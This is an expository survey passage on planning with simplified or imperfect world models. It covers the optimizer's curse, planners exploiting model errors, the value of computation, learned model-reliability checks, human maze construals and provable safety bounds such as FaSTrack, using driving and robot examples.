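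Training the model mainly on the states that matter for the task can help, but the model also needs data from outside those states. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near an expert's path, and the planner needed less data to learn cartpole. When they used only data very close to the path, performance fell because the model was unreliable as soon as the cart strayed. Similarly, a car's model trained only on good driving would be unreliable in a skid.

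Models of people can have the same fault. According to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), researchers who train robots with simulated humans mostly check how closely the simulations resemble real behaviour rather than how well the robots learn from them. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many attempts to train models for the purpose they will serve.

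One such attempt is value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation a planner performs with a model, which is to add the expected reward to the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses and $S'$ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions $v$ if this calculation gives the same result in both. A simple model can then replace a detailed one without loss, as long as the planner uses only those policies and value functions. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and only a perfect model qualifies when they include all policies and all value functions.

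Grimm and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can fail to find a value-equivalent model. When the designer can choose only from a limited class of models, the one that fits the data best may not be value equivalent even though another model in the class is. They argue that the principle of value equivalence helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model in board games and Atari games.

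A value-equivalent model of the bend can leave out the slide and simply assign a fixed cost of 11 to going fast and 4 to going slowly. But these costs are right only when a slide costs 100. Suppose designers build the model for a road with a soft verge, where a slide costs 10. Going fast then costs 2 and going slowly costs 3.1, so the car should go fast. If the car uses this model on a road where a slide costs 100, it will still go fast. A model that predicted the slide would need only the new slide cost to choose correctly.

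Low average accuracy can also overstate the danger. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may never enter the states where an inaccurate model is wrong. But it also warns that an agent may seek out the states where its model is wrong, even if there are only a few.

### The winner is usually an underestimate

An agent can end up in those states without any intention to exploit its model. Suppose the planner's cost estimates $\hat Q(a)$ are right on average but contain random errors. The estimate for the action it chooses will still be too low on average, because an action is more likely to look cheapest if the planner has underestimated its cost. In symbols,

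$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_a\hat Q(a)\Bigr]\;\le\;\min_a\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat Q(a)\bigr]=\min_a Q^*(a)$$

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions, where the chosen project tends to disappoint. If three options are equally good and each is estimated with an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the option that looks best will look 0.85 better than it is, on average. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value. According to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that article, if neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is overestimated by 0.54 on average, and the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98 percent of the time.

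The disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.85 with three equally good options to about 2.5 with 100. A planner that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps has almost ten million possible sequences, although their errors are far from independent.

The optimizer's curse becomes dangerous when the planner's estimates are worse for risky actions, which is likely if the agent has seldom tried them. Suppose the true penalty is 5 for braking and 8 for swerving. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for both actions, the planner almost never chooses to swerve. If the standard deviation for swerving is 5 instead, the planner chooses to swerve 28 percent of the time.

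Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. Each estimate moves towards what one would have expected before the analysis, and noisy estimates move further. This would make the swerve less attractive if noise had made it look better than it is. But the adjustment requires knowing how unreliable each estimate is, and a model that leaves out the slide gives the same wrong estimate every time, with no sign in its output that the estimate is uncertain.

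### When more search makes the plan worse

If planners favour plans whose costs the model underestimates, a more thorough search should sometimes lead to a worse plan, since it gives the planner more chances to find the model's errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this on other researchers' released world models, which are neural networks that predict a compressed description of the next camera image. The simulated tasks included Wall, in which an agent has to get through a door into another room, and Cube, in which a robot arm has to move a cube.

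The planner used the cross-entropy method. It sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled 300 new ones that resembled them, and repeated this 30 times. Tian and colleagues carried out the plan from every round, each time from the original starting position. In most tests, researchers report only how the final plan performs, often with replanning along the way.

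On the 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved. The decline on Cube was much smaller, from 68 to 64 percent.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much the planner selected for errors. After 10 rounds on Wall, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was real, but after 20 rounds only 44 percent was. Using the predicted cost to identify which of the later plans would fail was almost no better than guessing, with a score of 0.51 where guessing scores 0.5.

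The test was repeated with thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round. In the other six, it failed on 8 percent or fewer, so longer search is not harmful in general.

The cause on Wall was a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for every unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the search found plans that exploited this error. The model's validation error looked normal. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model with corrected positions, 82 percent of the final plans succeeded.

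They also found a fix that doesn't change the world model. A small second network infers which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success from 39 to 76 percent on Wall and from 64 to 79 percent on Cube, and added at most 3.1 percent to planning time. Where the planner had no problem to begin with, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

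Replanning hid much of the fault. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and lets the agent plan again. With a second plan, the ordinary planner succeeded 88 percent of the time, almost as often as with the check (89 percent). An agent that must get its first plan right can't rely on replanning. The experiment didn't test such an agent, since a failed plan on Wall just leaves the agent on the wrong side of a wall, and driving may differ. The warning about computation still applies. The planner searched for nearly three times as long as it needed to, and the extra time brought it closer to the best plan in its model but further from a good plan in the simulator.

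The model on Wall was wrong because of bad data. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) studied models that were wrong because they were too small, which is closer to deliberate simplification. In its Acrobot task, where a simulated gymnast has to swing up on a bar, the agent learned partly from real experience and partly from short sequences generated by its model. The generated sequences could speed up learning when the model's hidden layer had 64 or 128 units, but they severely harmed it when the layer had 4 or 16.

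A common way to detect a model's errors is to train several copies and see where they disagree. Disagreement reveals a lack of data, but it can miss errors that occur because the model is too simple. In a separate test on a simple curve, Abbas and colleagues found that the method fails when all the copies are too small, because they tend to settle on the same wrong answer.

### When a simpler model decides better

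When data is scarce, a simpler model can be safer. Suppose a road has 20 kinds of bend, and at each of them a fast car has a 5 percent chance of a slide that costs 100. Going fast has an expected cost of $1+5=6$, and going slowly costs 3 with no risk. Ten fast runs have been recorded for each kind of bend. A detailed model estimates the chance of a slide separately for each kind. On average, the records contain no slide for about 60 percent of the kinds, so the planner estimates the cost of going fast there as 1 and chooses to go fast. A simpler model treats all the bends as one kind and uses all 200 runs for a single estimate. About 97 percent of the time, these runs include enough slides for the planner to go slowly everywhere.

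Merging the bends failed when some of them were wet. It works here because the bends are alike, so merging them removes noise without hiding a difference.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a shorter horizon can help in a similar way. They judged policies with a discount factor of $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ but let the planner use a smaller $\gamma$. If the planner estimates transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

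$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it is zero when $\gamma=\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second comes from errors in the estimated model, and it grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. If each state has a single most rewarding action, a planner that considers only the next reward has one possible policy. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the number of possible policies rises to at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$, or 256 for ten states and two actions. A planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the errors in its data, which resembles the optimizer's curse.

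Like the simulation lemma, the bound is too loose to predict the actual loss. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first term alone is 90, when the largest possible loss is 100. So Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states and two actions. For each MDP, they estimated models from 5 to 50 short runs and solved them with different discount factors. The true factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of under three steps instead of 100. With more data, the best horizon was longer.

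In a second experiment, the planner had an accurate model of a problem too large to solve exactly, so it sampled possible futures from the current state. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. When computation was limited, a shallower search was faster and also led to better actions.

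The random MDPs give a different result from the car whose two-second horizon made it brake too late, because early choices in them have less lasting effects. Each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so within a few steps an early choice has little effect on where the agent is. For a car at 25 metres per second, a choice made now determines whether it can stop within 62.5 metres. Even with an accurate model, the loss from a short horizon depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of rewards and transitions that limit this loss.

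The two requirements can conflict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for the longest effective horizon at which a model cannot seriously misrank two policies. If "seriously" means by more than one step's maximum reward in both the model and reality, the formula reduces to

$$H=1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is now the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. For $\delta=0.1$, the horizon is 4.2 steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car needs at least 25 steps to see a stationary obstacle in time, and for that $\delta$ would have to be below 0.2 percent. (An effective horizon isn't a sharp cut-off, so the comparison is rough.) A terminal cost or a safe terminal set eases the conflict, because it lets the planner keep its predictions short.

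Simplification therefore helps if it removes more noise from the estimated difference in cost between two actions than it adds in bias. It does harm if the bias exceeds the action gap. With the 20 kinds of bend, the detailed model's estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of about 6.9, more than twice the gap of 3. Merging the 20 kinds reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 and adds no bias. Merging wet and dry bends adds a bias of 44.65 on the wet ones, which more data will not remove.

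Designers usually can't calculate these quantities, so they have to test. Jiang and colleagues chose the discount factor by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and scoring the plan on a model built from the rest. This worked nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data. But the score is an average over recorded experience, so if the records contain no crash, cross-validation can't show that a horizon is too short to avoid one.

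## How can an agent decide where it needs the detailed model?

A simple model is good enough for most of a drive, so an agent could save its computing time for the few places where more detail would change its actions. Zhang and colleagues' controller did this by switching between vehicle models according to speed and steering angle. Zhang and colleagues could work out the switching rule in advance because only those two quantities mattered. Usually an agent has to judge, before solving the detailed model, whether the solution would change its action.

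### The value of a computation

By Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation, more detail is worth having when the expected improvement in the agent's action exceeds the cost of the extra computation, including the delay. Suppose an agent has a belief $b$ about what its actions will cost. A computation $c$, such as solving the detailed model, changes that belief to $b'$ with probability $P(b'\mid c)$. If the agent acts as soon as the computation ends, the value of the computation is

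$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\min_a\mathbb{E}[Q(a)\mid b]-\sum_{b'}P(b'\mid c)\,\min_a\mathbb{E}[Q(a)\mid b']-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the expected cost of the action that looks best now, and the sum is the expected cost of the action that will look best after the computation. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

Suppose one bend in five is slippery, and the car can't tell which without solving its detailed model. On a slippery bend, going fast costs 11 and going slowly costs 4, as in the earlier example. On the other bends, which are safe, going fast costs 1 and going slowly costs 3. Without the detailed model, going fast has an expected cost of $0.8\times1+0.2\times11=3.0$ and going slowly has an expected cost of 3.2, so the car goes fast. With the detailed model, it can choose the right speed for each bend, at an average cost of $0.8\times1+0.2\times4=1.6$,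 which saves 1.4 per bend on average. If each second of computing costs 1, the car should solve the detailed model only if that takes less than 1.4 seconds. Once the car is too close to the bend to slow down, solving the model is useless however quickly it can be done, because the answer can't change the car's speed in time.

If only one bend in a hundred is slippery, the saving falls to 0.07, and the car should usually go fast without computing anything. If a slide also costs 10,000 instead of 100, going fast has an expected cost of about 11 and going slowly about 4, so the car should slow down even without solving the detailed model. Solving it would still save about 2, but only because the car would learn where it can safely go fast. An agent that suspects a danger can therefore be careful without modelling it in detail.

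Two computations may be valuable together even if either alone would be worthless. With Pineda and Zilberstein's actions A and B, for example, the planner had to restore two missing outcomes before it changed its choice. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes the choice of computations as an MDP of its own, whose states are beliefs and whose actions are computations. The value of a computation then includes the value of whatever the agent may compute next. But finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes, so practical methods often assume that the agent will act right after the next computation. These methods have outperformed planners that don't choose their computations at all, although they would stop too early with A and B.

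### Why choosing a model is hard

The formula depends on the agent's belief. If that belief comes from a model without slides, the agent is certain that going fast costs 1 and going slowly costs 3. It then expects no benefit from the detailed model and never solves it. To judge whether the slide matters here, the agent needs information about the slide, which the model left out.

An agent could find out where it needs the detailed model by solving that model, but this would use up the time that the simple model was supposed to save. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call this a paradox. Finding the best simplification by exact evaluation takes more work than planning with everything included.

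The 2018 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives a worst-case cost for one version of this search. The planner builds a 0/1 reduced model, in which each action keeps either one outcome or all of them. If $\tau$ is the longest time needed to evaluate one choice of outcomes, building the model takes time of the order of

$$O(|A|\,|S|^2\,\tau)$$

There are $|A||S|$ combinations of state and action. In the worst case an action can lead to any of the $|S|$ states, so for each combination the planner can try keeping one of about $|S|$ outcomes or keeping them all. If it could keep any subset, the bound would contain $2^{|S|}$ instead of $|S|^2$.

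Even the smaller bound allows 5.4 billion evaluations for a racetrack with 24,587 states and nine actions, which would take 63 days at a millisecond each. But real actions have few outcomes. With five outcomes per action, the planner would have to evaluate about 1.3 million choices, which would take 22 minutes. By comparison, Pineda and Zilberstein solved a full racetrack model in less than five seconds.

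Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that a planner needs a quicker, approximate way to decide where to use the detailed model, such as a rule based on features of the state. Their later 0/1 model for preventing risky replanning uses this kind of rule.

### Putting the missing cost back

Cost adjustment, the method from the same paper that restored the costs of 11 and 4 at the bend, avoids the choice, because the planner can keep its simple model everywhere. Rearranging the formula for the adjusted cost $C'$ shows why this works:

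$$C'(s,a)+\sum_{s'\in\theta'(s,a)}T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')=Q^*(s,a)$$

The left-hand side is the cost the reduced model predicts for taking an action and then behaving optimally, and the right-hand side is the action's true cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the planner chooses optimal actions everywhere, provided the goal is still reachable in the reduced model.

The adjustment can go wrong if the reduced model keeps the worse outcome. Suppose it keeps only the slide, after which the remaining cost is 100. The adjusted cost of going fast is then $11-100=-89$, so going fast lowers the total cost in the model. If actions with negative costs form a loop, the planner can lower its predicted cost indefinitely by repeating the loop. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore require every adjusted cost to be zero or more.

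Computing the exact cost adjustment requires solving the full problem. The approximate version therefore learns from small solved problems how the adjusted cost depends on features of the state, then uses this relationship to estimate costs in the large problem. In sailing problems, combining these learned costs with a 0/1 model gave nearly optimal plans in most cases and kept most of the reduction in planning time.

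The learned function returns a cost for any state, even one unlike those in the samples. If every sampled bend was dry, the function will give an icy bend the same cost as a dry one with the same curve, and the planner will get no warning.

### Learning where the model fails

A planner can instead learn to recognise where its simple model is unreliable. *Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning in Reduced State Spaces* (McConachie, Power and colleagues, 2020) does this for a robot that uses two grippers to carry a rope past hooks. Simulating the whole rope is too slow for planning, so the planner models it as an elastic band between the grippers. This model is unreliable near hooks because it leaves out the rope's slack, which can catch on them.

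McConachie and colleagues ran the planner 4,190 times in one simulated scene and compared the band's predictions with what happened to the rope. This gave them about 562,000 moves, each labelled reliable or unreliable. They trained a neural network to predict the label from the obstacles and the band's position before and after the move. The network correctly labelled 91 percent of the moves they held back for testing.

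The planner then rejected the moves that the network classified as unreliable, except for about one in 9,000, which it accepted at random. It made these exceptions because, when it had rejected all such moves, the network's errors had ruled out every way forward from some starting positions and left the robot without a plan.

The table shows results from 30 plans per scene, with and without the network. Planning times exclude a later step that smooths the path.

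| Scene | Successes without | Successes with | Planning time without | Planning time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hook, short rope | 18 | 30 | 0.6 s | 14.6 s |
| Simple hook, regular rope (training scene) | 20 | 29 | 3.7 s | 17.3 s |
| Simple hook, long rope | 23 | 29 | 6.8 s | 51.9 s |
| Simple hook, very long rope | 18 | 27 | 12.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Several hooks | 9 | 13 | 11.5 s | 44.1 s |
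| Complex hook | 0 | 20 | 3.7 s | 28.7 s |
| Engine | 1 | 10 | 4.8 s | 2.0 s |

The network improved the success rate in every scene, including six it had never seen. But two-thirds of the plans still failed around the engine, and planning usually took longer. In a separate test, a jointed arm had to reach targets without straining a weak joint. Planning took about 2 milliseconds without a network and 7 seconds with one. A slow-moving robot can wait that long, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel 140 metres while it planned.

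The network's input can also lack details needed to label a move correctly. McConachie and colleagues give the example of a car whose reduced state includes position but not speed. The same planned move past an obstacle is safe at low speed but ends in a collision at high speed. The training data then contain both labels for the same input, and the network cannot learn which one applies, however much data it is trained on.

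Even a perfect network only helps the planner avoid relying on inaccurate predictions. This is useful for a robot that can take the rope round the other side of a hook, but a car on a road with one sharp bend has no other route, so its planner needs a better model of the bend.

Such a network also has to learn from failures. McConachie and colleagues assume that the robot stops before it hits anything or overstretches the rope, so collecting failures is harmless. A sliding car can't stop like that, so its designers would have to collect slides in a simulator, and the network wouldn't learn about hazards missing from the simulator. The network did recognise new arrangements of hooks, but its training would not prepare it for a sticky surface.

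An agent can also learn from its prediction errors while it works. In Ratner (2022), *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models*, a free-flying robot called Astrobee plans a path through the air current from a fan that its model doesn't include, and the current blows it into an obstacle. The planner records the difference between the predicted and actual movement, and avoids that region in later plans. Another of Ratner's methods compares several models with the robot's measurements and adds new ones when none of them fits. For example, it detects that someone is holding one of a robot arm's joints. Both methods can respond to events that nobody planned for, but only after a prediction has failed. That may be soon enough for a robot in a slow collision, but it is too late for a car in a slide.

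### Detail for the next two seconds

An agent can use the detailed model for whatever is close, without trying to recognise dangerous places. The argument for this rule is that distant predictions are uncertain, so extra detail there adds little, and the agent can replan the distant part when it gets nearer.

*Multistage Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Urban Automated Driving* (Benciolini, Brüdigam and Leibold, 2021) presents such a planner for city streets. Its lower layer uses a kinematic bicycle model to plan the next two seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. Its upper layer plans 16 seconds ahead in steps of two seconds, treats the car as a point moving along its lane, and sets a target speed for the lower layer. The lower layer enforces the stricter safety distances.

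In one simulation, the car had to turn left at an intersection, across the path of an oncoming vehicle. With the lower layer alone, it drove at its normal speed, stopped to give way and then turned. With both layers, it sped up and turned before the other vehicle arrived. Its total penalty for sharp control actions and departures from the desired speed fell from 2,216 to 781. In another simulation, the car with both layers slowed early for a pedestrian and avoided a full stop, but the long slow approach raised the penalty from 1,992 to 2,049. Two simulations can't show how often the upper layer helps, and Benciolini and colleagues leave the question of when it is effective to future work.

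The rule fails when the agent must respond to a detail before that detail comes within range of the detailed model. Suppose a car approaches the wet turn from the earlier example at 30 metres per second. It can take the turn at no more than 9.9 metres per second, and even with full braking it needs 82 metres to slow to that speed. A detailed model with a two-second horizon covers only 60 metres.

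The distant model needs only a rough version of the missing detail to prevent this. In Benciolini and colleagues' planner, the upper layer can use a lower speed limit on sharp curves, although its model otherwise ignores curvature. Suppose the upper layer used the dry-road limit for this turn, 14 metres per second, and slowed the car gently to that speed. The car would then need only 10 more metres to brake to the wet-road limit, well within the detailed model's range.

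An agent that follows this rule doesn't have to recognise a danger to model it in detail. So it can handle a kind of bend it has never seen, as long as the detailed model includes grip and two seconds is enough time to respond.

### Splitting merged states when needed

A planner that merges states can split some groups again while it runs, producing a partial abstraction that is coarse in most places and detailed in a few. In the earlier example of a road with 90 straight positions and 10 bends, a car that splits only the next bend into wet and dry needs 101 states, compared with 200 if it records the weather everywhere.

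The agent can calculate the value of splitting in the same way as the value of any other computation. In the example where 5 percent of bends are wet, splitting lowers the average cost from 4.45 to 2.25, so it is worthwhile if the extra computation adds less than 2.20 per bend.

The agent also needs a quick way to find the groups worth splitting. It could compare cost ranges like those in the interval models that Schmidt and colleagues tested. At the bend, the ranges for going fast (2 to 51) and going slowly (5 to 7) overlap, so the missing detail could change the decision. If the range for going fast had been 2 to 4, going fast would have been better in every kind of weather, and the car could have left the group merged.

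Designers would have to compute the ranges from the full model in advance, but the car can compare them while driving in almost no time. A bend on black ice would fall outside the range if the full model contained only dry and wet roads. The comparison could then lead the car to leave a group merged when it shouldn't.

### How people simplify a maze

People also plan with simplified models, apparently without solving the full problem first. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, asked which details people keep. They call a simplified version of a task a construal. In their mazes, a construal $c$ is a set of obstacles that a person takes into account. Its value is

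$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for a maze that contains only those obstacles, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles included. Each step lowers $U(\pi_c)$ by 1, so including an obstacle is worthwhile if the plan would otherwise take more than one extra step. An obstacle in a corner that no good route passes isn't worth including.

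In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that the formula favoured. In other mazes, people also tended to remember obstacles that were far from the best route but affected which route was best, so they weren't just remembering whatever was near their path.

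Ho and colleagues also checked whether looking at the maze or moving through it could explain the results. Some new participants saw the same patterns for the same length of time but did an unrelated task. Others followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. When the analysis accounted for both groups, the formula still helped predict what the planners remembered. In another experiment, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse while planning, and the formula predicted which ones they uncovered.

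These results show that people's attention roughly follows the formula, but not how they do it. To make their predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer plan with every possible set of obstacles (128 sets for seven obstacles) and test each plan in the real maze. They say this procedure isn't meant to describe what happens in people's heads.

Chen and colleagues propose a process that needs less computation because it never has to compare whole construals. Their simulated person starts with almost no obstacles in mind, plans a route and follows it mentally, checking each step against the picture of the maze. If the next step would hit an obstacle, the person adds it to the mental model and plans again from there. The person may forget obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

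It also fits the data better. In the two experiments where people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, its predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho and colleagues' model. When people's memory was tested after planning, the two models did almost equally well (0.95 and 0.93).

A different task distinguished the two models more clearly. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after it fell through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but didn't change which bucket it landed in. Others could change the bucket, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated falls. The model based on each obstacle's effect on the outcome predicts better memory for the second group, but people remembered the first group better. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for Chen and colleagues'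 model and −0.65 for the outcome-based model. People seem to keep the details they encounter during mental simulation, even when other details matter more to the result.

This suggests how a person could end up with a bad simplification. If two routes look equally good and one is blocked further on, the person will notice the blockage only if they happen to simulate that route. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people can miss relevant moving objects unless someone points them out. Their own tasks use still pictures in which everything is visible, so they haven't tested the process on moving or hidden objects.

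The maze version would also miss the pavement robot's problem. Every move succeeds in its simulations, so a simulated walk along the pavement never enters the street, and the street never becomes part of the model. The version for falling balls includes random errors and would sometimes simulate a slide. But if each move has a 1 in 100 chance of a slide, ten simulated moves will include a slide less than 10 percent of the time.

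### Learning when to plan

An agent can also learn from practice when more thinking is worthwhile. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do this in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe the reward for a chain of reasoning as the amount it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The trained models wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. Oh and Gobet argue that a model should also assess a problem before it starts, because models that begin with a poor approach seldom recover. They don't test this proposal experimentally.

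*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) studies agents that must reach a goal as quickly as possible. At each decision, an agent can act at once using a fast policy or stop to plan. A plan of $k$ steps takes $0.5k$ units of time to compute and $k$ to carry out. The fast policy consists of four neural networks that learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. A separate policy learns when to plan. Its only inputs are the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and the previous choice, for each of the last four decisions, so it doesn't see the state itself.

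The table gives the average time per task, including planning. The last column shows the best of three agents that always planned, each with a different fixed plan length.

| Task | Learned choice | Always act at once | Always plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
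| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Steering to a goal | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

Of the five tasks, box-pushing is the closest to a dangerous one, because a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out. The agent acted at once in 44 percent of its decisions there and made long plans in the rest. Its average time rose from 24.3 to 73.9 without the uncertainty signal, and to 110.7 without the record of earlier decisions. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the agent learned to avoid quick decisions where a mistake would be permanent.

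Making planning slower led the agent to rely more on the fast policy, even in unfamiliar situations where that policy chose worse actions. This is reasonable when most mistakes only waste time. For driving, the agent's objective would have to include a heavy penalty for harm, or the agent would learn to save time in the same way.

Planning is a sensible response to a state that is new to the fast policy, but the planner in these experiments has a perfect model, and the world doesn't change while it plans. The uncertainty signal measures only the fast policy's uncertainty, so it can't show that the planner's model lacks a slide. It can also fail to flag a danger if the four networks confidently make the same mistake, as Abbas and colleagues found with copies of a model that was too small.

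## Can a plan from a simplified model be guaranteed safe?

An agent that can't tell where its simple model is wrong may still be able to act safely. It can plan with the simple model but act only if a separate check shows that the real system will stay out of danger. The check has to cover worst cases, often using a more detailed model. It is still easier than planning, because it only has to show that a proposed action is safe, not find the best one, and because engineers can do much of the work in advance.

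### How far can the car stray from its plan?

One approach is to compute the tracking-error bound, which is the greatest distance the real vehicle could stray from any path the simple model might produce. The planner then treats every obstacle as larger by that distance. If the plan avoids the enlarged obstacles, the real vehicle will avoid the real ones.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide has to pass through a gap of 3 metres. With a bound of 0.5 metres on each side, it needs 2.8 metres and has 0.2 metres to spare. With a bound of 0.7 metres, it needs 3.2 metres, so the planner finds no way through, although the gap is 1.2 metres wider than the car.

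A simple case shows where such a bound comes from. In the planner's model, let the car shift sideways at up to $u$ metres per second and reverse this motion instantly. The real car can change its sideways speed only at a rate $a$. Suppose it is $u^2/a$ behind the planned position when the plan reverses. It needs $2u/a$ seconds to match the new motion. In that time it moves $2u^2/a$ relative to the plan, so it ends up $u^2/a$ away on the other side. The bound is therefore

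$$B=\frac{u^2}{a}$$

If $a$ is 2 m/s², a planner whose model allows sideways speeds of up to 1 m/s has a bound of 0.5 m, and one whose model allows up to 1.2 m/s has a bound of 0.72 m. So only the planner with the less agile model can use the gap.

For real vehicles the calculation is harder. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, treat it as a chase. The simple model tries to escape, the detailed model pursues it, and the wind always blows in the worst direction. Let $r$ be the detailed vehicle's state relative to the plan and $\ell(r)$ its distance from the planned position. The worst distance that can ever occur, starting from $r$, is

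$$V(r)=\sup_{\text{plan, wind}}\ \inf_{\text{controls}}\ \max_{t}\ \ell(r_t)$$

and the smallest value of $V$ is the tracking-error bound. Real planners don't try to shake off their own vehicles, so the bound is pessimistic. But it holds for every path, which means that engineers can compute it before anyone knows where the obstacles are.

The same computation produces a table of controls that keep the vehicle within the bound. The vehicle needs this table only when it is close to the bound, and can otherwise use any controller, such as one that saves fuel. Herbert and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone flew in wind, followed paths from a three-variable planner, and detected obstacles only when they came within sensor range.

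Some vehicles can't keep up with their simple model however well they steer, so there is no fixed bound on the gap between the two. For these vehicles, the journal version of *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) computes a bound that grows over time by a known amount. It also explains that the analysis has to be done in advance because using it to plan directly comes close to real-time speed only for systems with one or two dimensions.

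FaSTrack's guarantee depends on the detailed model being accurate and on wind and other disturbances staying within the assumed limits. In the sideways example, if a wet road halves $a$ to 1 m/s², the true bound doubles to 1 metre. A car that still plans with 0.5 metres may hit the side of the gap, even though its plan passed the check.

### Enough time to stop

A distance bound doesn't help a car that sees an obstacle too late. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2017) therefore accounts for the time that sensing, planning and braking take. Its planner chooses a speed and a rate of turn for a simple model of the vehicle. Before the drive, a program computes the forward reachable set, which contains every position the real vehicle could reach under each choice, given a bound on the model's error. During the drive, the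 planner rules out every choice whose reachable positions touch an obstacle and picks the best of the rest. Researchers call later versions of this method reachability-based trajectory design.

Let $\tau_{\text{plan}}$ be the longest time that sensing and planning can take, $\tau_{\text{stop}}$ the longest time the vehicle needs to stop, and $T$ the length of each plan. Kousik and colleagues prove that a vehicle that starts with a safe plan will always have another one if

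$$\tau_{\text{plan}}+\tau_{\text{stop}}\le T\qquad\text{and}\qquad T+\tau_{\text{plan}}\le T_{\text{sense}}$$

where $T_{\text{sense}}$ is how far ahead the sensors reach, measured in seconds at top speed. The first condition leaves the vehicle time to finish planning and still stop within the plan it has already checked. The second ensures that it sees new obstacles early enough to include them in the next plan.

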